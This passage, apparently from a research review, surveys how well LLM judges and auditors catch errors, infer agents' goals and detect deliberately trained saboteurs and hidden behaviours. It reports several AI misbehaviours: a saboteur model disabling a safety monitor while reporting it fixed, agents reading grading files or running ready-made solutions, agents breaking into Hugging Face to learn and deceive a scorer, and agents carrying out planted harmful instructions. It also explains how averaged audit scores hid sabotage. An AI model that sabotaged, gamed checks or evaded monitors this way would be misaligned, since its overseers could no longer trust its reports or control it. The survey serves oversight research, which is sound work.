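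On harder problems, judges rejected more of the correct solutions. The researchers suggest that judges often solve the problem themselves, get it wrong, and reject a solution that doesn't match their answer. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many incorrect solutions they caught, which depended more on which model had made the mistake. When Qwen2.5-72B judged incorrect math solutions, it caught 68 percent of those from Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong model that makes an early mistake tends to build on it consistently, so its solution still looks coherent.

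Even if the judge accepted every correct solution, its approval would multiply the odds that the strong model's solution is correct by only 1/0.83, or 1.2. For the weak model, this likelihood ratio would be 1/0.32, or about 3. The judge's approval is therefore the weakest evidence when the agent is most capable. These figures come from unintentional mistakes, with no attempt to hide them.

A more skilled judge helps mainly with problems of medium difficulty, where grading accuracy rises steadily with the judge's own ability to solve problems. On hard math problems, accuracy levels off at around 65 percent (averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would give 50). On the hardest problems, and on solutions from strong models, filtering answers with GPT-4o helped little, and hardly more than filtering them with Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model.

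Language models that can't find the error in an answer seem to grade it on how it is written. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models judge pairs of solutions to math problems. The judges tended to pick the solution from the better model, even when it was wrong. The researchers could predict 70 to 75 percent of the verdicts from simple features of the text, such as the sequence of nouns and verbs, without considering whether the math was right. The judges reliably identified which model was better on average, but using them to choose between answers mostly did not improve the results.

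A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose one model solves 80 percent of math problems and another solves 50 percent, independently of each other. When exactly one of them is correct, a judge that always picks the stronger model's answer will be right 80 percent of the time, without reading any math. The judge has identified the better model, but its choices are no more accurate than that model's own answers. It would be useless against a strong agent that sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, because the agent would still write like a strong model.

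### Grading a model that is better than the judge

More grading doesn't solve this problem, because a judge's errors can favor some models over others. Suppose a judge's own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. Models A and B both get those 80 questions right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 10. The key is wrong on those 20, so a model scores on them only when it is wrong too. A therefore scores 80 + 15 = 95 and B scores 80 + 10 = 90, although B is better. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when every model is right wherever the judge is right. Real cases are less extreme, but when they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for ten leading models of 2024, the ranking changed considerably.

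One remedy is to have people label a small sample, measure how far the judge is off, and correct its other grades accordingly. Dorner and colleagues calculate how much labeling this can save. If *n* is the number of human labels and ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the truth, even unlimited grades from the judge can make those labels worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. They prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's grades are right no more often than the model's answers are, provided that the grades are right at least half the time. The judge can then at most double the value of the labels. For example, 500 human labels and a million grades from the judge would be worth no more than 1,000 human labels. In their experiments the savings were usually smaller, and exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

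The proof holds for both old and new models, but it concerns a model's average score, not whether a judge can catch a particular error. Dorner and colleagues also note that a judge can do better if its task is substantially easier than that of the model it judges. An overseer might therefore look for an easier question to ask.

### Asking whether the advice would work

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested whether the question makes a difference, using judges much newer than most of those above. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, explained that the family was denied because its assets were too high. This is true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be denied again because of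 the home.

Arunkumar had twenty models explain denials made under seven sets of rules, some from software that controls access to computer systems and some from American benefit programs. A program could work out exactly whether changing the facts named in an explanation could reverse the decision. Three judges, who saw the full rules and the details of the case, each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5. They rated whether the reasons were true, whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named, and how good the explanation was overall.

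The table shows how well these ratings separated explanations that could work from those that couldn't. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen explanation that could work received a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that couldn't, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how often each model's own explanations could work.

| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for correctness | Score when asked about correctness | Score when asked about the outcome | Own explanations that could work |
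|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 92% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 77% |

All three judges approved nearly every explanation when asked about correctness. They were often right to, since most of the explanations named a true reason, but the question didn't help the applicant. Two of the three separated the explanations well when asked about the outcome. General ratings of quality also separated them well, but partly because the judge had just considered the outcome. When GPT-6 Luna received each question separately, its score for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its score for the outcome stayed about the same.

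The better question did not make up for missing skill. Qwen3.8-27B judged much worse than the other two models despite having the same question and rules, and it was also the worst of the three at writing explanations that could work. With only three judges, the connection between judging and writing explanations is uncertain, and Gemma-4-31B wrote slightly better explanations than GPT-6 Luna but judged slightly less well. Some connection is still likely, because a judge has to apply every rule to the changed case to tell whether a change would be enough, and writing a good explanation mostly requires doing the same thing. Knowing the rules also matters, since the share of Gemma-4-31B's explanations that could work fell from 97 to 58 percent when it had to write them without seeing the rules.

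Other questions do require less skill than the task. Given a correct reference answer, a judge only has to check whether a response matches it, and Krumdick and colleagues' judges did this fairly well even on questions they had failed themselves. The family could find out whether the advice was enough by applying again. In both cases someone else has done the difficult part, either by writing the reference or by deciding the application. Explicit criteria may also help, since *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* finds that they make judges more accurate. But an overseer who can't check the verdicts couldn't tell that Qwen3.8-27B was a poorer judge than GPT-6 Luna. Arunkumar could tell because the program supplied the right answers, so an overseer would need at least some cases with known outcomes to choose a judge.

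A judge can recognize that advice is useless without knowing why the adviser gave it. A housing office that wanted to keep families out could name one true reason for denial at a time. The models in this experiment had a more innocent excuse for leaving reasons out, because the standard instructions asked for only two to four sentences for an official record. When Arunkumar added an instruction to name every rule that caused the denial, the share of Gemma-3-12B's explanations that could work rose from 23 to 84 percent. Most of its omissions therefore came from how it had understood the request, not from inability. An adviser that kept leaving out reasons after such an instruction would be more suspicious, but only in simple cases, because the smaller models' explanations still failed more than half the time when a denial had four or more independent reasons.

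## Can language models recognize a goal from a record of actions?

Researchers have also begun to ask language models to identify an agent's goal, usually from a record of its actions. Grading an agent's work, by contrast, doesn't require a judge to say what the agent was trying to do. In the experiments below, nobody had trained the agent to hide its goal, so the results show how well models attribute goals under fairly favorable conditions.

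### Choosing from a list

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four models on the kind of puzzle computer scientists use to evaluate plan recognition programs. Each model read the rules of a small world, the starting situation, a list of candidate goals, and some or all of the actions of an agent that had reached one of those goals. It then had to give each goal a probability and name the most likely one, or several if they tied.

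In one world, the agent stacks lettered blocks (about 20 candidate goals). In the others, it moves around a campus (two), delivers packages by truck (about seven) or shifts containers in a dockyard (about seven). For comparison, the researchers ran the landmark method, which scores each goal by how many of its necessary steps the agent has completed. Two of the researchers had helped develop this method. The table shows how often each shortlist included the right goal.

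| Share of actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

GPT-OSS did better than the landmark method on little evidence partly because it shortlisted more goals. Given a tenth of the actions in the blocks world, it shortlisted 6.6 goals on average, while the landmark method shortlisted 1.3. Its shortlist included the right goal 63 percent of the time, compared with about a third for a random shortlist of that length, so it was also using information from the one or two moves it was given. Given every action, it usually named a single goal.

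GPT-4o hardly benefited from more evidence. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge about which goals are likely and failed to combine the observations. It may also have done too little reasoning before answering. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, which is barely enough for the required list of probabilities and an explanation, and the prompt asked for the probabilities first. GPT-OSS wrote roughly 7,000 to 11,000. GPT-5.4 might therefore have done much better if it had reasoned at length before answering. Long reasoning wasn't enough for Qwen, which wrote the most and often returned an empty answer.

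In one blocks puzzle, GPT-5.4 described every move correctly and still chose the wrong goal. The agent put block U on T, then put C on U. GPT-5.4 recognized that this tower exactly matched one candidate goal, but it chose a taller tower, with C on U, U on R and R on T, because it assumed the agent was still building. That possibility was reasonable to consider, since the prompt didn't specify whether more actions would follow. However, an agent that wanted R under U would have put R there first. By our count, the taller tower takes six actions from the start, or 14 if the agent begins with the four it took (counting each pickup and each placement as one action). Ramírez and Geffner's method compares these two numbers and would have almost ruled out the taller tower.

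GPT-OSS often used a simpler procedure, working out where the blocks stood after the observed moves and counting how many of each goal's requirements were already met. This takes knowledge of the rules but no planning, and it fails when a halfway stage looks like a finished tower. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a form of inverse planning in which a language model, instead of a planning program, predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal. That method depends more on knowing how people do the task.

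Gusmão and colleagues didn't test whether their models could solve the puzzles themselves, but they cite other work in which leading models did nearly as well as specialized planning programs on familiar puzzles of this kind. If GPT-5.4 can also plan this well, being able to plan doesn't guarantee that a model can recognize someone else's plan.

### Naming goals that nobody listed

An overseer often has no list of candidate goals. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, illustrate this with a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The chatbot pays at once from the checking account and triggers overdraft fees. The customer wanted the payment scheduled for the end of the month and charged to a credit card, but hadn't said so.

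The researchers built 500 such misunderstandings from five standard planning worlds. In each, a person had two to six goals but told a robot only some of them, and was mistaken about the starting situation. A language model saw the rules, both versions of the starting situation, the goals the robot knew about, and the plan the person expected the robot to follow. It had to name all the person's goals, including the withheld ones. In the table, an answer counts as fully right if it includes every withheld goal and invents none.

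| World | Qwen3.5-27B: withheld goals found | Qwen: fully right | Qwen: answers with invented goals | Gemma-4-26B: withheld goals found | Gemma: fully right | Gemma: answers with invented goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 44% | 27% | 25% | 33% | 18% | 19% |
| Making children's snacks | 52% | 25% | 12% | 49% | 24% | 19% |
| Delivering packages | 66% | 45% | 7% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
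| Planetary rovers | 75% | 56% | 5% | 48% | 29% | 22% |
| Satellites | 55% | 15% | 5% | 30% | 8% | 17% |

A third model, Mistral-Small-24B, finished enough problems only in the blocks world, where it invented goals in 82 percent of its answers. Larger worlds weren't necessarily harder. The rover problems had more than ten times as many possible actions as the blocks problems, yet both Qwen and Gemma did better on them.

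Some of these errors may have been unavoidable. A plan that ends with A on B and B on C might serve someone who wants the whole tower, including where C stands, or someone who only wants A on B and B on C. Even a perfect planner could not always tell which of the resulting facts the person wanted and which were side effects. The low scores therefore reflect both the models' mistakes and cases where the plan doesn't determine the goal.

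None of the models asked a question unless told to. The researchers then had them question another language model, which knew the person's goals and answered for the person. Gemma afterward found more of the withheld goals in all five worlds, and its share in the blocks world doubled to 66 percent. Qwen improved slightly in the blocks world and got worse in the other four. Both invented goals more often than before, Gemma in about a third of its answers and Qwen in slightly more. The simulated person sometimes recited every goal and sometimes gave false information. A real person might give better answers, but might also be less willing to help the model find the goals. Sikes and Sreedharan did not test whether the models could have planned these tasks themselves.

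### Inferring intentions from what players say

Psychologists use the term "attributional inference" for inferring the likely cause of a person's behavior. Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, studied it with a word game played by six language models. Five players receive the same secret word, such as "banana," and the sixth, the spy, receives a related one, such as "apple." No player, including the spy, knows who the spy is. In each round, every player describes their word in one sentence without lying, then they all vote to eliminate someone. The spy wins by surviving until only two players are left.

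The researchers compared three kinds of player, using four models from 2024 or earlier. The simplest gave its description or vote immediately. The second first considered who was likely to be the spy, including itself. The third also guessed the other group's word and used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to test whether the clues fitted. In games between different kinds of player, the simplest kind won 10 percent of the time as the spy, the second kind 14 percent, and the third 17 percent.

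If everyone voted at random, the spy would survive four eliminations a third of the time, so the other players evidently recognized the spy more often than chance. But they may only have noticed that one clue sounded different. The researchers acknowledge that "intention" in this game means which of two similar words a player holds. Their separate score for attributional skill measures how closely a player's clues resemble the majority's word and the other players' clues, so it rewards blending in rather than correctly identifying anyone's intention. The judges were also players and could do the task as well as those they judged, so the game provides little evidence about an overseer who lacks the agent's skill.

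### Records of real work

In planning puzzles, the agent is competent, the goal is definite and the rules are complete. Arghal and colleagues doubt that agents built on language models satisfy the strong assumptions under which an observer can identify a goal from behavior, such as that the agent always chooses the best action and carries its goal over perfectly to new surroundings. Records of what these agents do contain detours, habits and accidents.

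*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) monitors an agent from outside by recording which programs it runs, which files it opens and which internet addresses it contacts. An agent's own log can omit much of this. For example, if the agent runs a script that copies its user's private keys to a stranger's server, the log may show only one successful command.

The researchers had three models from the summer of 2026 attempt 77 tasks three times each. The tasks came from many fields and included instructions and scripts written by experts. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three attempts passed every test. Two of the researchers, working separately, read the monitoring reports for these successes. They found that the agent had done something unrelated to the task in at least one attempt in 16 combinations (18.2 percent), and that it had reached the result without using the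 expert guidance in 15 (17.0 percent). They disagreed about at most two combinations on either question.

One task was to find the invented references in a bibliography. The expert guidance said to look up each reference's DOI, a unique identifier for publications. One agent noticed that three DOIs looked odd, searched for the titles instead, found no clear match and concluded that those references were fake. It was right and passed all nine tests, but it might have wrongly flagged a real reference with an odd DOI and an obscure title.

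The 18.2 percent includes actions that apparently served the assigned goal, so it doesn't measure how often agents had hidden goals. In the same bibliography task, the readers counted a general web search as unrelated because the task hadn't called for one, but the agent's notes describe the search as a fallback after its other lookups had failed. Other findings are more suggestive of a hidden goal. DeepSeek V4 Flash opened the files used for grading in 6 of its 27 successful tasks, and in two tasks it ran the benchmark's ready-made solution. An agent trying to pass the tests has more reason to do this than one trying to solve the problem, although the latter might also open a test file to learn the answer's required format.

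Bühler and colleagues did not measure whether the two readers could have done the tasks, but many of these observations probably didn't require that ability. For example, someone who couldn't write a financial report can still see that an agent read the tests before writing one. The readers did need to know what each task called for, and they consulted the agent's own log when its intent was unclear.

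Knowing what an agent did may not be enough to tell what its goal was. Bühler and colleagues mention a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent uploaded data to a public website without permission. The agent already had the data and wanted a web address that its browser tool could cite, but an overseer who saw only the upload might suspect theft. In another experiment, the researchers planted harmful instructions in the expert guidance, and the agent carried them out in 18 of 25 runs. Fixed rules about files and connections caught 14 of these and raised no false alarms. The harmful purpose belonged to whoever wrote the instructions, and the agent may have had no goal beyond following its guidance.

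Language models can also find specific actions in such records. In *No More, No Less* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge read 814 records of agents working at a command line and reported whether the agent in each had acted on a distracting instruction. Its answers matched an automatic check 95 percent of the time. The distraction was already known, however, whereas an overseer looking for an unknown goal doesn't know which action would reveal it. *AgentHorizon* (2026) finds that judges of long computer tasks may confirm that the requested output exists but miss the one action that makes the work unacceptable.

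### Judging by the reply alone

An overseer who can't follow an agent's steps might read only its final message. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested what a language model misses when it reads only that message. He simulated a customer-support desk with a written procedure and a scripted agent that always followed it. He then made faulty copies of the agent's work by changing one step at a time. In one kind of fault, the agent refunded the right amount without checking that the customer was eligible, and the customer got the same reply as if it had checked.

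A judge that saw only the request and the reply, the small model Qwen2.5 14B, seemed to catch many such faults. For the four kinds that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faulty runs. But it flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often, since the two looked identical to it. Mohammadi therefore recommends measuring

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

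Paired discrimination was zero for these faults. When he ran the same judge on newer software, it flagged only 20 to 26 percent of them, and paired discrimination was still zero. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones, even though it was given every step.

Given every step and instructions to check each one, Qwen flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. When it was given the same steps but a question only about the reply, its paired discrimination fell from 1 to 0.69. It still flagged every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but it missed most cases in which the agent had looked up the wrong thing.

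Even when the judge checked the agent's steps, it usually missed false promises in the reply. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply, such as a claim to have canceled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge caught the promise of an apology with a voucher all eight times, but caught the other three promises only once in 42 runs. An agent could therefore follow the procedure perfectly and still mislead the customer in its last sentence without the judge noticing.

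A program inserted these faults, so there was no motive behind them. Even a judge that catches every skipped eligibility check can't tell from one case whether the agent was careless, in a hurry or helping a friend get a refund. It would have to compare cases to see whether the skipped checks favored the same people.

### When the judge is bad at the task

Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B do the support work. It failed 13 of 60 cases, including all ten in which the order had already been refunded, and always by stopping too early. When the same model judged these runs with every step in view, it flagged only 6 of its 13 failures, compared with 44 of the 50 runs that Mohammadi had cut short artificially. It may have missed the same problems when judging the runs as when doing the work. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the artificial runs ended with a message that the case was still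 pending, while the failures it missed ended with what sounded like an answer.

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared doing and judging more directly. They had six models carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, then judge recorded attempts at such tasks. All six did poorly at carrying out tasks whose steps had to come in a certain order. One of them, JEV, completed 71 percent of tasks with two independent parts, such as putting two pencils in a drawer, but only 15 percent of those with ordered parts, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table. It tended to put the mug on the table without heating it first.

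When judging attempts, JEV recognized useful steps much better if it was also given what happened afterward. In one record, it scored opening the microwave 0.20 out of 1 when given only what came before, and 0.76 when given the whole attempt. Its scores also depended on the question. When asked whether each action had helped, JEV gave actions that completed part of the task an average of 0.66 and actions that changed nothing 0.30. When asked whether the task would succeed, it gave them averages of 0.63 and 0.58. A small model trained on JEV's judgments of whether actions helped completed 83 percent of the household tasks, almost twice as many as JEV itself.

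This is encouraging for an overseer who can't do the task. Inferring a goal normally requires planning, but seeing what happened next can replace some of it. The overseer might therefore wait until the work is finished and then check which actions helped to achieve each candidate goal.

Liu and colleagues did not test whether judges could infer the goal, since their judges were always given it. JEV also had more skill than its results suggest. When the researchers removed the part about the table from the instructions, it usually moved toward heating the mug, so it could identify the right step but tended to take the easier one. A judge with no knowledge of what a microwave is for might infer less from the same actions. The consequences also appeared within 30 actions, whereas an agent with a hidden aim may take actions that advance that aim only after the record ends.

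We found no experiment that varies a judge's ability at a task, keeps the agent's goal fixed and asks the judge to name that goal, though one may exist. Gusmão and colleagues propose a test that would come close, in which meaningless names replace the familiar ones for objects and actions. Earlier studies found that language models plan much worse with meaningless names. The puzzle, the agent's moves and its goal stay the same, so only the judge's grasp of the task gets weaker. If a model recognized goals equally well under both sets of names, that would be good evidence that goal attribution doesn't depend on being able to do the task.

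## Do audits find goals that a model has been trained to have?

An alignment audit investigates whether an AI model has goals its developers did not intend. Unlike the researchers who tested goal recognition on planning puzzles, developers who examine a new model don't know the right answer. If an audit finds nothing, the model may have no such goal, or the audit may have missed one. Researchers therefore test auditors on models to which they have deliberately given an unwanted goal.

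### The blind auditing game

In a blind auditing game, one team trains a model to behave in some unwanted way, and a second team investigates the model without knowing what the first team did. Samuel Marks and colleagues used this format in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), and other researchers have since varied it. The auditors may have to sort several models into harmful and harmless ones, as in the sandbagging audit by Taylor and colleagues. They may instead have to identify a model's hidden behavior, which is harder because they have no list of candidates.

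An auditing game shows how often auditors find a goal that another team trained into a model. Whether they would also find a goal that arose by accident depends on how closely it resembles the trained one.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic uses its Claude models to help develop later ones, so a model with the goal of harming the company could also corrupt its successors. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the kind of audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model would detect such a model.

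The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. They told it to sabotage the company's work and recorded what it did. Then they removed the instructions and the model's private reasoning from the records and trained new models on the rest. The new models learned to sabotage Anthropic without being told to.

The researchers made three saboteurs this way. One learned from a model told to do as much damage as possible, and the other two learned from a model told to be subtle. One of those two was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it commit serious safety violations. The two benign models were the original model and a copy trained on documents based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. On most work unrelated to Anthropic, the saboteurs behaved much like the benign models,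 so an auditor who tested them only on such work would have had little to find.

An automated auditor, itself a language model, put the models into invented situations. It produced about 2,100 transcripts, a score for each kind of misbehavior, and a written report on each model. Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, which someone flipping a coin for each model would do one time in 32. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model.

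In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists and reported that the service was fixed. In another, an employee who lacked the authority ordered a saboteur to release an AI model outside the company. The saboteur refused, as a loyal model would, so an auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favor. But in its reasoning, the saboteur mentioned a "hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that refusing might earn it more freedom to do so later.

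Bowman knew Anthropic's models and its auditing methods well, so his success is little evidence of how an overseer without such experience would do. Three saboteurs are also a small sample, since an audit that catches half of all such models would catch all three one time in eight.

### How averages hid the evidence

Without Bowman, the automated auditor would have flagged only the saboteur that had learned to do as much damage as possible. The auditor did not describe the other two as saboteurs in its reports, and those two scored no worse on average than the benign models.

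The auditor had almost always marked the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but those notes did not appear in the final reports. The scores probably failed because all five models often misbehaved in erratic ways unrelated to sabotage, which obscured the few clear cases.

For example, suppose an auditor rates 2,000 transcripts from 0 to 10 for suspicious behavior. Ordinary transcripts average 3, with a standard deviation of 2, and ten transcripts with blatant sabotage get a 10. Those ten raise the overall average by only 0.035, while chance alone typically moves it by about 0.045 (2/√2000). The average therefore can't reveal the sabotage, but an auditor who reads the ten highest-rated transcripts will find it. Bowman found many of the incriminating examples in a similar way, by reading transcripts that had scored high for bizarre behavior.

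Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores alone would have exposed every saboteur if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released Sonnet 4.5. But the benign models also scored clearly worse than the released model, so a threshold set at its level would have flagged all five models.

### Why overt sabotage takes less skill to recognize

Two of the examples used to train the saboteurs show how much the skill needed to spot sabotage can vary. In one, a model asked to tidy up some code deleted a folder of test data. Someone who can't program can still see that the folder is gone and that nobody asked for this. In the other, a user asked whether an account needed administrator rights for a task. The model said the account needed more rights but suggested that a more restricted role might do, which was wrong. The advice sounds prudent, and only someone who knows what each role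 allows would recognize it as bad.

Someone who spots bad advice may still not know why the model gave it. When the researchers had a language model look for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, it found such flaws in the benign models' work too. When they had it look only for clear signs, such as destruction that no mistake could explain or an open statement of intent, it found none in the benign models' work. A clear sign is therefore strong evidence of sabotage, but a single subtle flaw is weak evidence because it is almost as likely to come from a benign model.

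Treutlein and colleagues expect that auditors would have to look at a model's average performance over many tasks to catch one that only ever makes plausible mistakes. Averages would then be the main evidence, even though they hid overt sabotage. But the auditors would also have to grade the work and know how well an honest model would do, so they would again have difficulty telling sabotage from inability. The researchers had not seen their automated auditors do this effectively.

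The saboteurs were easy to detect for other reasons too. Nobody had trained them to hide from an audit, and some admitted their goal in their private reasoning. Bowman missed some of the evidence. Given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to plant security flaws at Anthropic. A model that recognized an audit could behave well until it was over, like the chess adviser who waits for the final.

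### Naming a behavior that nobody listed

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task with many more models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors. Some of the behaviors suggest a goal, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Others, such as flattery, may be just habits, so an auditor who identifies one hasn't necessarily found the model's goal.

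The researchers trained the models to have each behavior, using either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess. Before this second step, the models trained on documents admitted their behavior in about 51 percent of test conversations, and those trained on conversations did so in about 9 percent. The more effective of two methods for training the models not to confess reduced these figures to about 2 and 1 percent, respectively.

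The auditor was an AI agent that questioned a model, kept notes and submitted up to ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. It succeeded if another language model judged that any guess was correct. Allowing ten guesses makes the test fairly lenient, since a developer would still have to find out which one was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

The agent succeeded about 37 percent of the time with conversation alone. It easily found behaviors that appeared in nearly every reply, such as flattery, but often failed to trigger those that appeared only in certain situations. The two best tools raised its success rate above 50 percent. Both had a second language model write many varied prompts, ran them on the model under investigation, and gave the agent the results.

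One of these tools exposed a model that praised the work of Anthropic's researchers and gave everyone else normal feedback. An auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic would have seen nothing unusual. The tool got the model to write messages as if it were a user. Because the model had trained on conversations with Anthropic's researchers, in some of them the user claimed to be one. When the tool sent those messages back, the model responded with lavish praise, so the auditor didn't have to guess that claiming to work at Anthropic would change its behavior.

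Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped less overall, and mainly with the easier models. In one exception, the agent used such a tool and found a model's opposition to AI regulation in 88 percent of its attempts on one version of the model, compared with none when it could only talk to the model.

### When good evidence doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether their output contained enough information to identify the hidden behavior. Some tools that did well on this test hardly improved the agent's results. The researchers give several reasons. The agent often used a good tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. It also followed false leads because some tools made models look misaligned when they weren't. Sometimes it saw the hidden behavior but dismissed it as an incidental quirk.

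Checking a tool's output is easier when one knows which behavior to look for, much as LLM judges graded better with a reference answer. The agent had to work out which of many oddities mattered. A better tool may therefore help an overseer little unless the overseer also knows what is normal for a model.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Models trained on documents were much easier to audit than those trained on conversations, and one of the two methods of training models not to confess made them much harder to audit than the other did. The success rates therefore may not hold for goals that a model picks up in ordinary training.

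### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Nobody had trained these agents to have a secret goal for auditors to find, so no one could check an explanation of the break-in against a known goal. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's early explanation was that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test they were taking.

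Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, came to a different conclusion. Two of them worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

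The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data as proof that it succeeded. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to the data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

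Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. The most persuasive evidence is that, within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct data for any task, and one of them confirmed that the method worked. If they had only wanted the answers, they would have had little reason to break into another company to get them.

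But the agents also believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the data in an unintended way, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to deceive it. They had been trying to do this for two days before the attack. Some had even agreed to end their runs early so the others could learn what happened when an agent submitted its work.

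The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have gotten full marks by submitting the data they had. An observer who assumed they knew this would find the attack senseless or look for a more sinister reason. The observer who thought Alice liked fast food made a similar mistake about what she knew.

The agents' reasoning supports the same conclusion. The investigators had AI systems examine the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every reason each agent gave.

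| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

This reasoning is probably more candid than most of what an agent writes. Many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it.

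### Rival explanations

The table is consistent with OpenAI's early account, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have wanted both information about the scorer and solutions or records. When asked for each agent's main motive, the AI systems named the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators caution that these two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might want the record of a successful attempt either so it could copy the solution or so it could see what the scorer had accepted.

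Some agents may have had no definite plan. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often couldn't explain how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful to share. The agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack reasoned that even records of failed attempts might contain new ideas.

Others may have joined because their peers had. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the message board took part, and many wrote about helping "the collective." An OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to work together in some situations, but the investigators had agreed not to examine how the behavior arose in training. Some agents gave up their own chances for the group, but this is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, because several of them believed the scorer would fail them anyway and thought they had little to lose.

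The investigators could largely rule out that the agents had misunderstood what was allowed. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found none that decided it was permitted. One refused to take part. Another gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it." None tried to alert a person, and only three to six considered it. But Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This suggests that most of them were indifferent to the rules rather than hostile to the people who made them, though the investigators did not test what the agents would have done if more harm had been possible.

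In other incidents, the agent's beliefs are harder to separate from its goal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that believed what it was told might have attacked the same systems whether or not it cared about avoiding harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case without such an error. The AI Security Institute had connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

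### How far to trust the investigation

Most of the Hugging Face records were too long for anyone to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively when it gave a harmful file an innocent description.

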